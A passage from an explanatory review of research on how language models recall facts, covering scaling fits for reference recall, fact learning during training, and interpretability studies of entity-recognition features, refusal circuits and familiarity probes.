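where b is an unknown positive exponent. A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less noise. Concept frequencies roughly follow a power law, with a few very common concepts and a long tail of rare ones, so as the noise falls, the model recalls concepts further down the tail. The share of a topic's concepts that it recalls then grows as a power of the model's parameter count P multiplied by a power of the topic's frequency S. Taking logarithms turns that product into a weighted sum. Since a share can't exceed 1, Smith and colleagues pass the sum through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which traces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. They chose the logistic function because it is convenient, and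 it doesn't follow from the argument about noise.

To fit the curve, the researchers asked each model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex index of research, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The researchers used these counts as a proxy for how often each topic appeared in the training text, which they could not measure. An automated service looked up each reference and scored its title, identifier, authors, year and venue. A reference with only the year wrong scores 0.70, because the year has a weight of 0.15 and a contradiction is subtracted from the total rather than scored as zero. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to get its quality. One of them co-founded the service, but the others checked it against human judgments. It agreed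 with 94.4% of those judgments and never accepted a fabricated reference as real.

The main fit uses 16 dense models, which are models that use all their parameters for every token. They come from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The fitted curve is

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19),

where P has to be in billions for the coefficients to reproduce the reported scores. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic of mobile banking, which has 17,971 works. The size term is 1.48 × 1.845 = 2.73 and the topic term is 0.46 × 4.255 = 1.96. The sum is −0.50, and the logistic function turns this into a predicted quality of 0.38. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes and topics.

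| Parameters | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) | Mobile banking (17,971) | Climate change (1.2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

In this formula, making a model ten times larger improves its score as much as choosing a topic with about 1,650 times as many works. Size alone accounts for 42% of the variation across the 384 pairs of model and topic, and the full formula accounts for about 60% (R² = 0.599). Much of the rest comes from differences between model families. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, without its reasoning mode, has only 0.05. Quality tended to rise with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models tested, which included closed models of unknown size.

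Smith and colleagues divide the curve into a floor, a ramp and a ceiling. At the floor, models fill in templates, as when Llama 3.2 1B gave nine political science references and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. On the ramp, quality rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithms of model size and topic frequency. Near the ceiling, gains are small, and the largest closed models score between 0.76 and 0.81. The best model overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scores 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. Their printed coefficients give about 33 trillion, but either figure is more than 20 times the parameter count of the largest model in the study whose size is known.

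### What the ramp averages over

The smooth rise in recall describes averages over a topic's references, not single facts. The theory behind it treats recall of each concept as all or nothing. The model recalls a concept if its signal is above the noise and fails to otherwise, so the average rises as more concepts cross that threshold. The data can't distinguish this mix of recalled and unrecalled concepts from graded knowledge, because the researchers collected only one list per topic, at temperature 0.

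Llama 3.1 405B produced 72% fully verified references and 13% unverified ones, and Llama 3.1 8B produced 30% and 42%. The remaining 15% and 28% were partly right. This may not show that models know a single fact by degrees, because a reference contains several facts, and a model may know the title but not the year. When Smith and colleagues scored only whether the title was exactly right, the fit hardly changed (R² = 0.604), though this score is also an average over a topic.

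The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the larger model recalled less-cited papers. The result is consistent with either a citation threshold for recall that falls as models grow or a chance of recall that rises steadily with a paper's citations. The models also chose which papers to list, and broad topics have more famous papers to choose from. A model could therefore score higher on a broad topic without knowing any particular paper better.

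### Following facts through training

Researchers can study how a model learns individual facts more closely by testing it repeatedly during training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They wrote the biographies from templates and held some back for testing, so a model could do well only if it had learned the facts and not just the sentences. They compared each model with an ideal guesser who knows how common each birthplace or employer is but nothing about any individual.

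The models learned in three phases. They quickly matched the ideal guesser, then made no visible progress for a long time, and finally began to learn facts about individuals. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. To find out what was happening during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch, but replaced its attention patterns with those from a snapshot of an earlier run. The new model had no plateau when the snapshot came from after the earlier run's plateau. The model was evidently learning during the plateau how to carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer has to appear.

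This delay affects all facts at once, so it doesn't show that individual facts appear suddenly. Once the model has the machinery for recall, accuracy rises gradually, but the published curves are averages over the whole population and would look similar if the model learned each fact in one step. The paper concludes that the final model doesn't retain data from before the end of the plateau, which complicates the idea that every exposure adds something. Exposures also help more, at least early on, when some people appear much more often than others, because the model leaves the plateau sooner and can then use the same machinery for everyone else.

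Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of a single exposure in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, and continued their training with passages about invented entities mixed in. Some models received a passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, some received ten paraphrases of it, and some received it once. After every step, the researchers measured the log probability of a key phrase in sentences that repeated the passage, reworded it or combined several of its statements.

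The curve for a single test sentence rises over several steps after the model trains on the passage, peaks within about 50 steps and then declines. When the passages come back, the average curve jumps at each exposure and partly declines before the next. Forgetting is fast at first and then slows. The model loses about as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 after the peak as between steps 100 and 1,000. Jumps were larger for sentences that repeated the passage than for reworded ones, and larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. They were no larger late in training than midway through, so a model doesn't seem to get better at absorbing facts as it trains.

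Such gains can make a correct answer appear suddenly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is asked where Maren Oldervik was born, and it gives the correct answer, Bergen, a probability of 0.02 and Oslo 0.30. Each exposure raises the natural logarithm of Bergen's probability by 0.6, and it then falls by 0.2 before the next exposure. For simplicity, Oslo stays at 0.30.

| Exposures so far | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
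|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Bergen" | 2% | 4% | 10% | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| Greedy answer | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | Bergen | Bergen |

A researcher who checks only the greedy answer would conclude that the model learned the fact at the seventh exposure, but sampling many answers would show the probability of the correct one rising much earlier. If the exposures were so far apart that the model lost the whole 0.6 gain each time, Bergen would stay at 2% no matter how long training lasted. Chang and colleagues propose that real facts have such a limit on the gap between exposures, which they call a learnability threshold, and that this is why models fail on rare facts. They inferred the threshold by extending their forgetting curves and did not test it directly. If they are right, whether a model ever learns a fact could be close to all-or-none, even though the fact's strength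 changes gradually.

These results are the most direct evidence that a single fact can have an intermediate strength, but they have limits. Log probability can change a great deal while the model's answers stay the same, since a rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 would not show up in any ordinary sampling test. The test phrases also contain invented names from the passages. One passage describes political reform on Mars under a leader named Zorgon, and the phrase to predict is "Zorgon's leadership". Training on that passage could make "Zorgon" more probable in any sentence about Mars, whether or not the model had learned who led the reform.

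In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 real facts in 12 languages at many points in training. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mention both its subject and its object. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and hardly improved in the next 350,000. Late in training, the share of correct answers was almost a linear function of the logarithm of frequency, with a correlation of 0.93. The model gave one answer per question, so this share is again an average over facts of similar frequency.

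Liu and colleagues also tried to predict which facts the model would recall from a frequency threshold alone, which comes close to testing whether recall switches on after a certain number of exposures. In English, the best threshold was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly. Predicting success every time would do almost as well, because the model answers about 80% of the English questions correctly. In Arabic, the threshold was 3,485 documents and accuracy was 83%. Nearly all of the errors there were the 209 questions that the rule marked as failures but the model answered correctly. Many of the exceptions seem to come from transfer between languages, since a fact that is rare in Catalan may be common in English. A threshold on exposures in one language is therefore a poor test for such a switch, and each fact could still have its own sharp threshold.

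### How sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve

A prominent theory holds that models learn in discrete steps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model's knowledge and skills consist of indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be the ability to recall a fact or carry out an algorithm, and at any moment a model either has it or lacks it. The theory has to explain why the average error of language models nonetheless falls smoothly as they get larger, following a power law.

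The explanation depends on how often the model needs each unit. Suppose that it needs the kth most useful quantum with a probability proportional to k^−(α+1), that it learns quanta in order of usefulness, and that each missing quantum adds the same error whenever the model needs it. After the model has learned n quanta, the remaining avoidable error is proportional to the total probability of those it still lacks:

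Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α.

With α = 1, a model lacks the quantum it needs 5.8% of the time after learning ten quanta, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. Each new quantum reduces the error in a step, but the steps soon become too small to see. The 11th quantum removes about 9% of the remaining error, and the 101st only about 1%.

Michaud and colleagues built a task that fits the theory. It combines 500 small problems, some much more frequent than others. In each, the network must determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Networks solved each problem quite abruptly, but at different points in training, so the average error fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found that across 64 problems of this type, the average error took 22.6 times as long to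 fall as the median for a single problem. A smooth average over facts, topics or test sentences is therefore weak evidence that models know facts by degrees.

The evidence from language models is less favourable to quanta. Michaud and colleagues looked at how the error on individual tokens changed across the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text. The error on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but more often it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many, and suggest that a gradual improvement reflects several quanta. In a simple example from Minniti and colleagues, the error on a two-part problem fell in two steps as the network learned one part and then the other. But the theory can then fit almost any curve, because even a perfectly gradual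 one could come from many small quanta. The theory also usually underestimates how quickly error falls with the number of training steps, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which shares the assumption of discrete units.

What the network is learning also matters. In the parity problems, any one or two of the three relevant bits give no information about the answer, so a network gains little until it has found all three. A link between a name and a place can be learned gradually, because a training step that makes "Bergen" slightly more probable after "Oldervik was born in" already reduces the error. The recall mechanism that Zucchet and colleagues found behaves more like a quantum than the individual facts recalled through it do. Models may well acquire skills abruptly and individual facts gradually, and experiments on parity problems can't rule this out.

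### What exact counts of exposure add

Most studies of popularity, including those of internal signals that track it, rely on Wikipedia page views, which measure how often people look up an entity rather than how often a model read about it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models on English Wikipedia after labelling the entities in every passage, including indirect mentions such as "the team", so they could count how often a model had seen a subject and an answer together. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, this count tracked accuracy better than page views or the number of passages that mentioned the subject or the answer alone. Facts about the same entity may differ widely in exposure, since a famous person can have an obscure birthplace. The count is still approximate, because a passage can mention a person and a city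 without saying that the person was born there.

The counts also show that, between 170 million and 1 billion parameters, larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer ones. Smith and colleagues, who tested models of up to 405 billion parameters, found that recall extends to more obscure papers as models grow. An S-shaped curve could explain both results, because small models recall almost no rare facts and have to grow a great deal before they recall many more.

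Gottesman and colleagues then tested their largest model every 20,000 steps and recorded which facts it had gained and which it had lost. Both gains and losses occurred at higher rates among facts that appeared more often in that stretch of training, a pattern they describe as not yet understood. The higher loss rate may partly reflect how they count losses, which appears to be as a share of all the facts seen in the interval, including those the model did not know. If the model knows 60% of the frequent facts and 5% of the rare ones, and loses a tenth of what it knows in each group, the loss rates are 6% and 0.5%. The losses themselves are easy to explain if many facts sit close to the point at which the model's top answer changes, since small updates would then switch the answer back and forth.

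In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to larger models, the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2. They searched the training text for the exact names of entities, then used multiple-choice questions to compare very frequent entities with those that appeared exactly once. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also measured consistency, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one.

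| | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, frequent entities | 86.5% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy, entities seen once | 53.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
| Consistency, frequent entities | 92.7% | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| Consistency, entities seen once | 74.0% | 76.0% | 82.5% |

The accuracy on entities seen once seems to contradict a strict learnability threshold, because the effect of a single exposure should have faded long before the end of training. But a search for exact names misses nicknames and misspellings, so the true number of exposures may be higher. Models can also guess better than the 25% expected from random choice. When Ye and colleagues asked the same models about events after their training data ended, the models got between 33% and 44% right. These figures probably underestimate how well the models can guess, because the researchers had removed every question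 that any of the models could answer without seeing the options. The smallest model's 53.6% on entities seen once is still about 20 points above its score on these later events, though the usual comparison with 25% gives a gap of nearly 30. Ye and colleagues attribute the remaining failures on rare entities mostly to poor recall of facts that the model has stored.

Their figures also allow a rough test of whether the models know some facts firmly and guess at the rest. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model perfectly knows some of the facts about entities seen once and treats the rest like questions about later events, which it answers correctly about a third of the time with a consistency of about 74%. To reach an accuracy of 53.6%, it would have to know about 30% of the facts, and its overall consistency would be about 82%. The measured consistency is 74%, and the larger models each fall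 about six points short of predictions calculated the same way. The models are therefore less consistent on these questions than a mixture of firm knowledge and ordinary guessing would predict, as they would be if they knew some of the facts weakly. However, the two sets of questions come from different sources, and the wrong options may be more plausible in one than in the other.

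## Internal features that mark an entity as known or unknown

The best evidence for a known/unknown switch comes from a model's hidden states just after it reads a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find latents that are active on entities a model knows and inactive on those it doesn't, or the reverse. The same latents work across people, films, cities and songs, and turning one of them up could make a model refuse to answer. The latents respond to whole entities, so one might show that a model recognises the name Maren Oldervik, but not whether it knows where she was born.

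### Searching for recognition latents

The researchers took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, each with three to six attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They gave two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model a sentence to complete for each attribute and checked the completions with loose string matching. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none right, and discarded entities for which it got exactly one right.

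Next, they recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name. In the sparse autoencoders they used, a latent's activation is zero until the hidden state points far enough in its direction to pass a learned threshold, and positive above that. They scored each latent by how often it was active:

separation score = share of known entities with activation above zero − share of unknown entities with activation above zero.

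A latent that is active on 80% of known films and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.70 for films. To find unknown-entity latents, they reversed the subtraction. They computed the score for each entity type separately and ranked latents by their lowest score, which favours latents that work for all four types. They also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

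The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller Gemma model, and then levelled off. The best latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were also in the middle layers.

The correlation between the latents' activation and token probability was below 0.07 in all three models, which suggests that the latents don't just track how predictable a token is. This was a concern because famous names are easier to predict from their first few tokens. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%, so at least 41% activated neither. If the latents cleanly separated known from unknown entities, the unknown-entity latent would have been active on nearly all of the titles, although some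 may reuse familiar phrases.

### The missing middle

Even if Gemma recognised entities by degrees, this method would have made recognition look all-or-nothing. The dataset lists three attributes for each player and six for each film. A player was excluded if Gemma got one attribute right and two wrong, while a film with two right and four wrong counted as known, just like a film with all six right. The separation score then treated every activation as either on or off. The table shows two invented latents, one that is either on or off and one whose activation grows with each attribute the model gets right.

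| Film attributes right, out of six | Label | Activation of a switch-like latent | Activation of a graded latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | discarded | 0 or 12 | 2 |
| 2 | known | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | known | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | known | 12 | 12 |

Both latents are active on every known film and on no unknown one, so both score 1, the maximum. A latent that was active on every film, but more strongly on films the model knew more about, would score 0, and the search would miss it. The separation scores don't compare activation strengths within the known group, and they leave out the discarded entities. Researchers could test for degrees of knowledge by making that comparison and including those entities.

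Guessing also makes the labels less reliable. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of films but guesses each of the six attributes correctly 10% of the time. It will get two or more right for 11% of the films, which are labeled known, and exactly one right for another 35%, which are excluded.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their labels contain such errors and say they wanted only a reasonable separation between the groups. They describe the search as a method for binary features. To find signs that a chat model was about to answer wrongly, they instead compared average activation strengths, and the best latent separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Researchers could make the same comparison with partly known entities.

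Kaplan and colleagues also left out the cases between known and unknown, and *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) compares known entities with substitutes that never appeared in the training data. The cases in between may not be rare. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) reuses the Wikidata entities and sorts questions about them into 16,932 that Llama 3.1 8B knows and 131,611 that it doesn't. Another 4,696 questions belong to neither group, which is only 3% of the total but more than a quarter of the number of known questions.

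### Effects on recall and refusal

The attention operation in each layer has several parts, called heads. In Gemma 2, early heads combine information from a name's tokens at the last one, and later heads carry attributes from there to the position where the answer should appear. Given the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". They attend more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones.

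Steering with the known-entity latent increased attention to the name, and steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced it. Ferrando and colleagues compared these effects with those of ten random latents. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than every random latent in both Gemma models, and significantly more than seven of the ten in Llama. The top unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. Where the effect holds, weak recognition could prevent a model from retrieving a fact stored in its parameters.

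The researchers then tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer questions about unfamiliar entities. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities of each type while adding the unknown-entity latent's direction at about twice the size of the hidden state. The model refused almost every time. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in that direction, refusals fell sharply. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma and not at all in Llama. It did, however, make Gemma invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

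The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any training to refuse. Refusal after fine-tuning therefore seems to rely on a distinction between known and unknown entities that the model already made. Che and Li (2026) repeated the steering on 400 questions in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, and refusals, including expressions of uncertainty, rose from 33% to 79%.

### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

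Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have proposed a circuit that would explain how recognizing an entity controls whether Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to answer. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which replaces parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret, then maps how the substitute's features contribute to a given output. These features play the same role as latents.

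According to this account, any question put to the chat model activates a group of "can't answer" features. The outcome depends on whether something suppresses them:

- **An unfamiliar name.** When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, features for unknown names strengthened the "can't answer" signal. Nothing suppressed it, and the model said it could find no record of him.
- **A familiar name.** When they asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "basketball".
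- **A familiar name and a missing fact.** When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were active and suppressed the refusal, although the model had no correct title to give.

The researchers tested the circuit by changing the strength of these features. Boosting the "known" features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, and suppressing them strongly enough for Karpathy made it refuse to answer. But boosting the unknown-name features did not make it refuse the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also needed strengths well above those that occur naturally, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

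### From a graded signal to a yes-or-no answer

The "known" features were active for Karpathy, but more weakly than for Jordan. This is one of the few reports of how strongly such features respond to a partly known entity, and it fits graded recognition better than all-or-nothing recognition. However, it covers only one partly known name, and the two questions differed in subject, since the one about Jordan concerned a sport and the one about Karpathy concerned a paper.

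A circuit of this kind can turn a graded signal into what looks like a yes-or-no decision. Suppose that the default refusal has strength b, that recognition of the name subtracts k from it, and that the model's first word commits it to either refusing or answering. A simple model of that choice is

P(refuse) = σ(b − k),

where σ is the logistic function. The table shows the result for b = 6.

| Recognition signal k | 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 12 |
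|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing | 99.8% | 88% | 62% | 38% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Greedy response | refuses | refuses | refuses | answers | answers | answers |

A researcher who recorded only greedy responses would find two kinds of name, even though the recognition signal takes six different values. The threshold also doesn't necessarily depend on which facts the model knows. If Oldervik's name gives a signal of 6.5, the model will attempt any question about her, whether or not it knows the answer.

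Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, at increasing steering strengths. It answered "Berlin, Germany" without steering and "Germany" at a strength of 100. At 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. The model went from answering to refusing in a single step, although the strength rose in equal steps. At much higher strengths, its responses became erratic, and it began to change the player's name.

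Whether a model answers depends on what else is in the prompt as well as on recognition, so the same stored knowledge can lead to an answer or a refusal. In preliminary results from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku said it didn't know the square root of 27 when told to act as a preschool student, but answered correctly without the role. Features for the role and a feature for difficult problems both strengthened the "unknown answer" pathway. The difficulty feature was also active when the model was told to act as a graduate student and answered correctly, so that feature alone was not enough to cause a refusal.

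### Whether models normally use these latents

Steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but strong steering may have effects that never occur in normal use. Che and Li therefore set the unknown-entity latent to a value near the top of its natural range, at the last token of the name. Across 400 new questions about unknown entities, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When they set the latent to the much higher value reached in the published steering, refusals rose by 12 points. The published steering had a larger effect partly because it also changed every later token of the prompt.

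They also paired questions about known and unknown entities, for which Gemma's refusal rates differed by 27.7 percentage points. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value from the unknown entity to the known one reproduced 12% of this gap, and copying the known-entity latent's value reproduced 5%, but neither result was clearly different from zero. The latents can indicate whether Gemma recognises an entity, but they seem to carry little of the signal that determines whether it refuses.

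The known-entity latent also failed to explain recall. Che and Li tested recall on 500 entities, using a common name and a rare one for each, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the latent's average activation. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of the gain in accuracy, while copying only the latent's value recovered none. The higher activation may mean that a model recognises the same entity more strongly under some names than others. But the average would also rise if the latent switched fully on for some pairs and did not change for others.

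A single latent may be too narrow to capture recognition. Che and Li also tested the direction between the average hidden states of known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying an entity's position along this direction reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, but undoing it removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Llama's result makes sense if other parts of the model carry the same information and can make up for the loss. These tests compared only known and unknown entities, so they also don't measure recognition of entities in between.

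Attempts to find the circuit in other models have had mixed results. An independent experiment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found no default refusal in the base model, which has had no training to refuse. It identified 106 features active for three famous people and for none of the invented names. Removing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 1.8%, less than removing 535 random features did. Boosting 4,697 features specific to Michael Jordan raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%, but those features presumably include some for basketball itself, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of recognition.

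Some apparent signals of ignorance may reflect style. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke down the direction associated with refusal and found features for hedging, politeness, official language and apology. Only one feature promoted the word that opens a refusal. The study found no feature that marks a made-up answer, which is consistent with the idea that models make things up when a default refusal fails.

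### Reading a latent as a measure of recognition

On held-out entities, Che and Li measured an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. An on/off detector with no false alarms would get the same scores by detecting about 75% of known entities and 49% of unknown ones. The latents therefore make many errors, even after the researchers removed the entities that would be hardest to classify.

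Sparse autoencoder latents also tend to be weaker detectors than ordinary probes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question. On the dataset used for the search, the best latents were about 80% accurate, compared with 90% for linear probes. Both transferred unreliably to other datasets, including one that tested whether the model recognised celebrities. Good latents for celebrities existed at an earlier layer, but a search on a different dataset missed them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) likewise found that probes built on latents offered no advantage in ordinary conditions.

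Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are good at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for, while accepting that they may be worse at detecting a concept chosen in advance. By that argument, sparse autoencoders were a sensible way to discover that Gemma represents whether it recognises an entity, but a probe would better measure how strongly it recognises a given one.

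The activation threshold makes weak recognition hard to detect. If a latent's threshold is 10, hidden states that match its direction with strengths of 3 and 9 both give an activation of zero, while a strength of 11 gives 11. An entity whose match is just below the threshold therefore looks the same as one the model has never encountered. Measures that use more of the hidden state can avoid this problem. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), such measures could distinguish real but unfamiliar entities from invented ones.

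## Whether familiarity with an entity rises by degrees

A probe's score can show partial recognition that a latent's activation threshold would hide. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced KEEN, a probe trained to predict the share of questions about an entity that a model will answer correctly. Grzegorz Brzezinka later ran two studies of familiarity, an internal signal that the model has encountered an entity before, whether or not it can state facts about it. Both are single-author preprints that have not yet passed peer review.

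### Predicting how well a model knows an entity

For an entity with n questions, KEEN's target is

y = (questions answered correctly) / n.

Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 entities from PopQA and used facts in Wikidata to write roughly five questions about each. They counted a question as answered correctly if the model's response to at least one wording of it contained any recognised form of the right answer. Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so its target for him is 0.67.

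To get the probe's input, which includes none of these questions, the researchers gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the entity's name. They recorded the hidden states at the name's last token in three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled each number in these states to run from 0 to 1 across entities, then averaged the three layers to get a vector z. The probe's prediction is σ(θ · z), where σ is the logistic function and θ is a list of weights trained to reduce the squared error. They tested the probe on a fifth of the entities, which they had kept out of training.

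Across six models, KEEN's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the true shares. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. Raw page views are a weak baseline because a few pages get most of the traffic. KEEN also did better than the logarithm of page views, though in one test by only 0.66 to 0.65.

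In that test, the models wrote biographies, and probes predicted what share of the claims in each one Wikipedia supports. Probes trained for this task reached correlations of 0.66 for Vicuna 13B and above 0.7 for Pythia 12B. Probes trained only on the questions still reached about 0.6, so what they learned applies beyond one set of questions.

Fine-tuning provides the best evidence that KEEN scores reflect a model's knowledge of an entity and not just the entity's fame. Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. Accuracy on that entity rose by 0.16 on average, and its KEEN score rose by 0.18, although its name and popularity had not changed. Accuracy on other entities fell while their KEEN scores barely changed. The researchers suggest that the model still encoded facts about those entities but could no longer recall them.

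KEEN's correlations are still compatible with a known/unknown switch. If the true shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a score that was high for the better-known half of the entities and low for the rest, with no values in between, would correlate with them at 0.87. The target also measures how many facts about an entity the model knows, not how strongly it knows any one of them, and KEEN can't predict which questions the model will fail.

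The probe may also pick up what kind of thing an entity is. In a version that uses the words a hidden state promotes, words such as "Players", "Senator" and "Movie" raised the predicted score, while numbers, abbreviations and word endings lowered it. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the hidden states of poorly known entities hold less content. Alternatively, questions about some kinds of entity may be easier, and the probe may have learned which kinds.

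### Famous, obscure and invented names

The first of the two preprints, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, covers four sizes of Bielik, a family of models built for Polish. Brzezinka chose 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four groups: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each prompt asked for one sentence saying who or what the entity was. Brzezinka took the measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

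Brzezinka used a linear probe and two measures that need no training. The small neural network in each layer contains thousands of units, called neurons, and the untrained measures describe how widely activity spreads over them. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ², IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ², S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

IPR, the inverse participation ratio, is high when a few neurons dominate, and the entropy S is high when activity is spread across many. For four neurons, IPR is 0.25 if all are equally active and 0.94 if one has 97% of the total activity and the others have 1% each. Brzezinka calls both measures dispersion and reports the better one for each model. The table gives AUROCs for athletes and the number of famous athletes about whom the model was right in all five sampled answers.

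| Athletes | 1.5 billion parameters | 4.5 billion | 7 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous or invented, probe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Famous or invented, dispersion | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Famous or obscure, dispersion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Obscure or invented, dispersion | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Famous athletes answered fully correctly, out of 42 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 19 |

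The results for cities, writers and musicians were similar, with dispersion between 0.95 and 1.00 for famous against invented names. Probes trained on one group also worked on the others, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

Choosing the best of several dozen layers inflates an AUROC even when there is no real difference to detect. To measure this, Brzezinka shuffled the "famous" and "invented" labels thousands of times and repeated the whole search on each shuffle. In 95% of shuffles, the best AUROC stayed below a threshold of about 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the model and the measure. No shuffle matched the real results for famous and invented athletes. When Brzezinka chose the layer on half of the names and tested it on the other half, dispersion still reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97.

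A model may process invented names differently for reasons unrelated to familiarity. The comparison of famous and obscure athletes avoids this problem because all the names are real, and dispersion separated the two groups at least as well in three of the four models. Name length could have helped a little in the two smaller models, where the number of tokens alone gives an AUROC of 0.69. In the two larger models it gives 0.52, which is close to chance.

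If familiarity worked like a switch, obscure names should look much like invented ones, except for the few that the model happens to recognise. With only two states plus random noise, the margins above 0.5 by which famous names beat obscure ones and obscure names beat invented ones could total at most 0.5. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the margins are 0.50 and 0.32, a total of 0.82, so no single two-state signal could produce both.

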